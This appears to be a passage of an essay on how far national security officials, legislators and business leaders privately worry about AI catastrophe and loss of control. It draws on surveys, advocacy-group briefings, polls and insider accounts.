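Only 10% of respondents would give priority to AI that is both highly autonomous and general-purpose, which is roughly what the leading companies are trying to make. Most preferred to limit either its autonomy or its range of tasks. Of the measures against catastrophic risk they were asked about, they had the most faith in testing models and the least in international coordination.

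### What they say about their colleagues

The researchers also asked an open question about the biggest gap in the security community's understanding of AI. Respondents usually answered that their colleagues underestimate how fast AI is improving. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Another said that the national security enterprise "does not yet feel the AGI". Asking about the biggest gap presupposes that one exists, which invites complaints, and specialists in any subject tend to think their superiors neglect it. The survey doesn't report what percentage of respondents think the community understands AGI or superintelligence well.

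Respondents complained that senior officials lacked technical knowledge, that the government had no independent way to test AI companies' claims, and that nobody had set out what to do if a warning sign appeared. They were evenly divided on whether there would be any reliable warning signs before an AGI-like system arrived. Several feared that officials who depend on companies for their knowledge would end up adopting the policies those companies wanted.

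One respondent complained that leaders had "focused too much on the risk", and others rejected the terms AGI and superintelligence as useless for policy. About 63% of respondents expected AGI-like systems by 2032, but twenty people said such systems would never lead to superintelligence.

If these people are right about their colleagues, the typical security official pays little attention to AI risk, and the worried ones are specialists who know they are in the minority. That could explain why the group's median estimate is 33% while the agencies they work for hardly mention the subject. A general who has never heard the argument won't put it in a threat assessment, even if his AI adviser is alarmed.

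### What the survey could not reveal

The Institute for Security and Technology's announcement of the launch event, *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), calls this the "first unclassified survey" of national security practitioners. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't mention any rule against classified answers, but respondents with clearances could not legally have revealed secrets, so they could give an opinion but not explain that it came from a secret programme.

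Secret knowledge might still have affected their forecasts. An official who knew that a hidden laboratory was close to AGI would presumably expect AGI before 2032. The forecasts were close to published ones, so probably few respondents had such knowledge. But if five of the 111 had, their answers would hardly have moved the median. The survey is therefore some evidence against a secret shared by most AI specialists in government, but almost none against one kept by a few people.

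The complaints about expertise are a little more useful as evidence about secrecy. A secret programme of any size would employ people who could test frontier models, and respondents who said the government couldn't test them evidently hadn't heard of any such staff.

### Legislators behind closed doors

ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted the British bill to ban superintelligence, has briefed politicians on the risk of extinction since late 2024. Leticia García Martínez, who gave many of the briefings, described them in May 2025. By then she had met more than 70 British parliamentarians. Only a little over a third were in the House of Commons, and the rest were in the House of Lords or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

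She estimated that 80 to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot for tasks such as drafting a speech. This was more than three years after the government wrote about non-aligned AGI in its national strategy, and eighteen months after the Bletchley summit. A state can evidently be openly aware of AI risk while most of its legislators know very little about the subject.

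Many UK parliamentarians were willing to speak about AI risk once somebody had explained it to them. By December 2025, more than 100 had signed ControlAI's statement, which said that superintelligent systems would threaten national and global security and called for binding rules on the most powerful AI. The two Houses of Parliament have about 1,400 members, so the great majority had not signed.

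ControlAI wants laws against superintelligence, and it benefits if politicians seem ignorant but easy to persuade. People who agree to meet such a group are also probably more sympathetic than those who don't reply. Signing required little commitment, too. Labour's manifesto had already promised binding rules, so a Labour member could sign without believing that AI might kill everybody. ControlAI's claim that politicians knew little is more credible than its claim that it persuaded them, partly because the first agrees with what reporters heard about Congress in 2026.

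Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made their case to American politicians while promoting their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the book claims that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. The two have said that some members of Congress shared their worry in private but felt unable to express it. That would be private concern in the sense used here, with embarrassment as the motive. But the two didn't name the members, who may have agreed only out of politeness.

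Some legislators spoke openly about AI risk. In June 2025 Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked witnesses at a public House hearing whether a country might lose control of an advanced AI that then acted on its own. She doesn't appear to have suffered for it. Her example suggests that some members felt embarrassed to raise the subject, but not strongly, and that those who kept quiet had often not thought about it.

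### Chief executives and their conferences

In June 2023 Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a professor at the Yale School of Management, polled 119 chief executives, including the leaders of Walmart and Coca-Cola, at an online meeting. CNN reported that 34% said AI could destroy humanity in ten years, and another 8% said it could do so in five. The remaining 58% said it could never happen and that they weren't worried.

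Newspapers reported that 42% of chief executives thought AI might destroy humanity. The question was whether AI *could* do this, and someone who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand can truthfully say yes. In answer to another question, 58% said that talk of an AI catastrophe was not overstated. If the same people answered both, at least 16% must have said that AI could never destroy humanity and also that the warnings weren't exaggerated. Perhaps they were thinking of a smaller catastrophe, or answering in a hurry between speakers.

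The poll also came two weeks after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, so some respondents may only have been repeating the news. Still, about 50 heads of large companies said this in a poll that didn't publish individual answers, and few chief executives outside the AI industry had said anything like it in public.

Paul Tudor Jones, a hedge fund manager, told CNBC in May 2025 about a private conference of some 40 people he had just attended, where four leading developers of AI models spoke. According to Jones, one of them said he was buying 100 acres in the Midwest and stocking it with cattle, chickens and provisions. The developer also thought it would take an accident that killed 50 to 100 million people for the world to take the danger of AI seriously.

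The man is probably sincere, since he is spending his own money to prepare for disaster, though rich people have bought remote farms for many reasons. Jones didn't name him, so nobody can compare the remark with what he says in public. Like the NSA's briefing to Senator Warner, the closed meeting stayed private for only a few weeks before one listener made it public.

Bilderberg, an annual private conference of about 130 politicians, executives and academics, publishes its topics and participants but no record of what they say. Artificial intelligence was a topic as early as 2015. In 2024 the first two topics were "State of AI" and "AI Safety", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind attended. In 2025 the AI topic was "AI, Deterrence and National Security". Britain made a similar change of emphasis that year when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security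 Institute.

Such agendas show that powerful people had the chance to hear the argument from men who had publicly signed a warning about extinction. People who suspect secret awareness sometimes cite them, but they don't show that anyone present agreed, or even that "AI Safety" meant loss of control. The group also listed the topic on its own website, which it could easily have avoided if it wanted to hide its interest.

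### Is it all marketing?

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies how automated systems affect people, argued in 2026 that talk of extinction is an industry strategy. If that is right, the executives' warnings are nearly worthless as evidence. The general argument for this view is partly that such warnings advertise a product's power, as noted earlier. It is also that they draw attention away from harms regulators could deal with now, such as discrimination or fraud, and towards a future danger that only the companies' own experts seem qualified to handle.

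Some of the practitioners shared part of this suspicion. One told Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that companies would keep manipulating the definitions of AGI and superintelligence "to create hype for investment". Another said the companies' models "fail drastically" in national security work today.

The journalist Garrison Lovely, who writes about the AI industry, rejects the explanation that AI companies' warnings are marketing. The worry is older than the companies. Turing and Good wrote about it before anybody had an AI product to sell, and Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence in early 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI. People with nothing to sell also voice it. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable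 estimate.

Critics can answer that a company may use a fear it didn't invent. They can also point to what companies do about regulation, though this evidence is less decisive than either side suggests. In 2024, OpenAI opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which was written to prevent AI catastrophes. This counts against the idea that the company wanted strict rules to keep out smaller rivals, but it fits the idea that the company wanted frightening talk instead of rules.

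A better test is to compare what executives say in public and in private. People who invent a fear for marketing should express it more strongly to customers and journalists than to colleagues. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned in September 2026, described the opposite. He wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear privately. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that he also accused both companies of playing down the potential power of what they are building, which companies using fear as marketing would be unlikely to do. Jones's story about the farm also suggests that the fear is sincere.

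Two witnesses aren't many, and Coxon was trying to raise the alarm. He also wrote that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized" the stakes, so he wasn't claiming that everyone in the industry was secretly terrified. The leading executives most likely hold the fear sincerely and also find it useful. A chief executive who thinks AI is dangerous and that his own company is the most careful one can mean what he says about the danger and still benefit from saying it.

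Even if the marketing theory is wrong, officials who learn about AI mostly from companies may adopt the companies' fears along with their forecasts. In that case, a security official's estimate of 33% is good evidence that she is worried, but it isn't an independent check on whether the people who briefed her were right.

### How far private views differ from public ones

The clearest way to measure private concern would be to ask a randomly chosen half of a group of serving officials to answer under their own names and promise the others anonymity. The difference between the two halves' answers would show how much people hold back. The practitioner survey promised confidentiality to everybody, so it can't separate worries that respondents hide from worries they would willingly discuss in public.

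It does give a better starting figure for the earlier illustration of how much to infer from public statements. That illustration assumed a 20% chance that an official takes loss of control seriously, which silence lowered only to 17%. If taking it seriously means seeing at least a 10% chance of it within ten years, the starting figure among the specialists the institute invited should be between 28% and 87%. With the same likelihood ratio of 70/85, silence would lower these to 24% and 85%. An official who works on AI policy and never mentions loss of control could therefore easily be worried about it.

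The difference between private and public views seems widest among these specialists. Their agencies publish a sentence or two about keeping humans in control, while many of the specialists see a substantial chance that this will fail within ten years. But they rank the dangers in much the same order as their superiors do in public, and they disagree about whether to slow down. The gap is probably small among legislators, because most had no view until somebody briefed them. The heads of the main AI companies signed a statement in 2023 acknowledging the risk of extinction, but they may be more frightened than they say.
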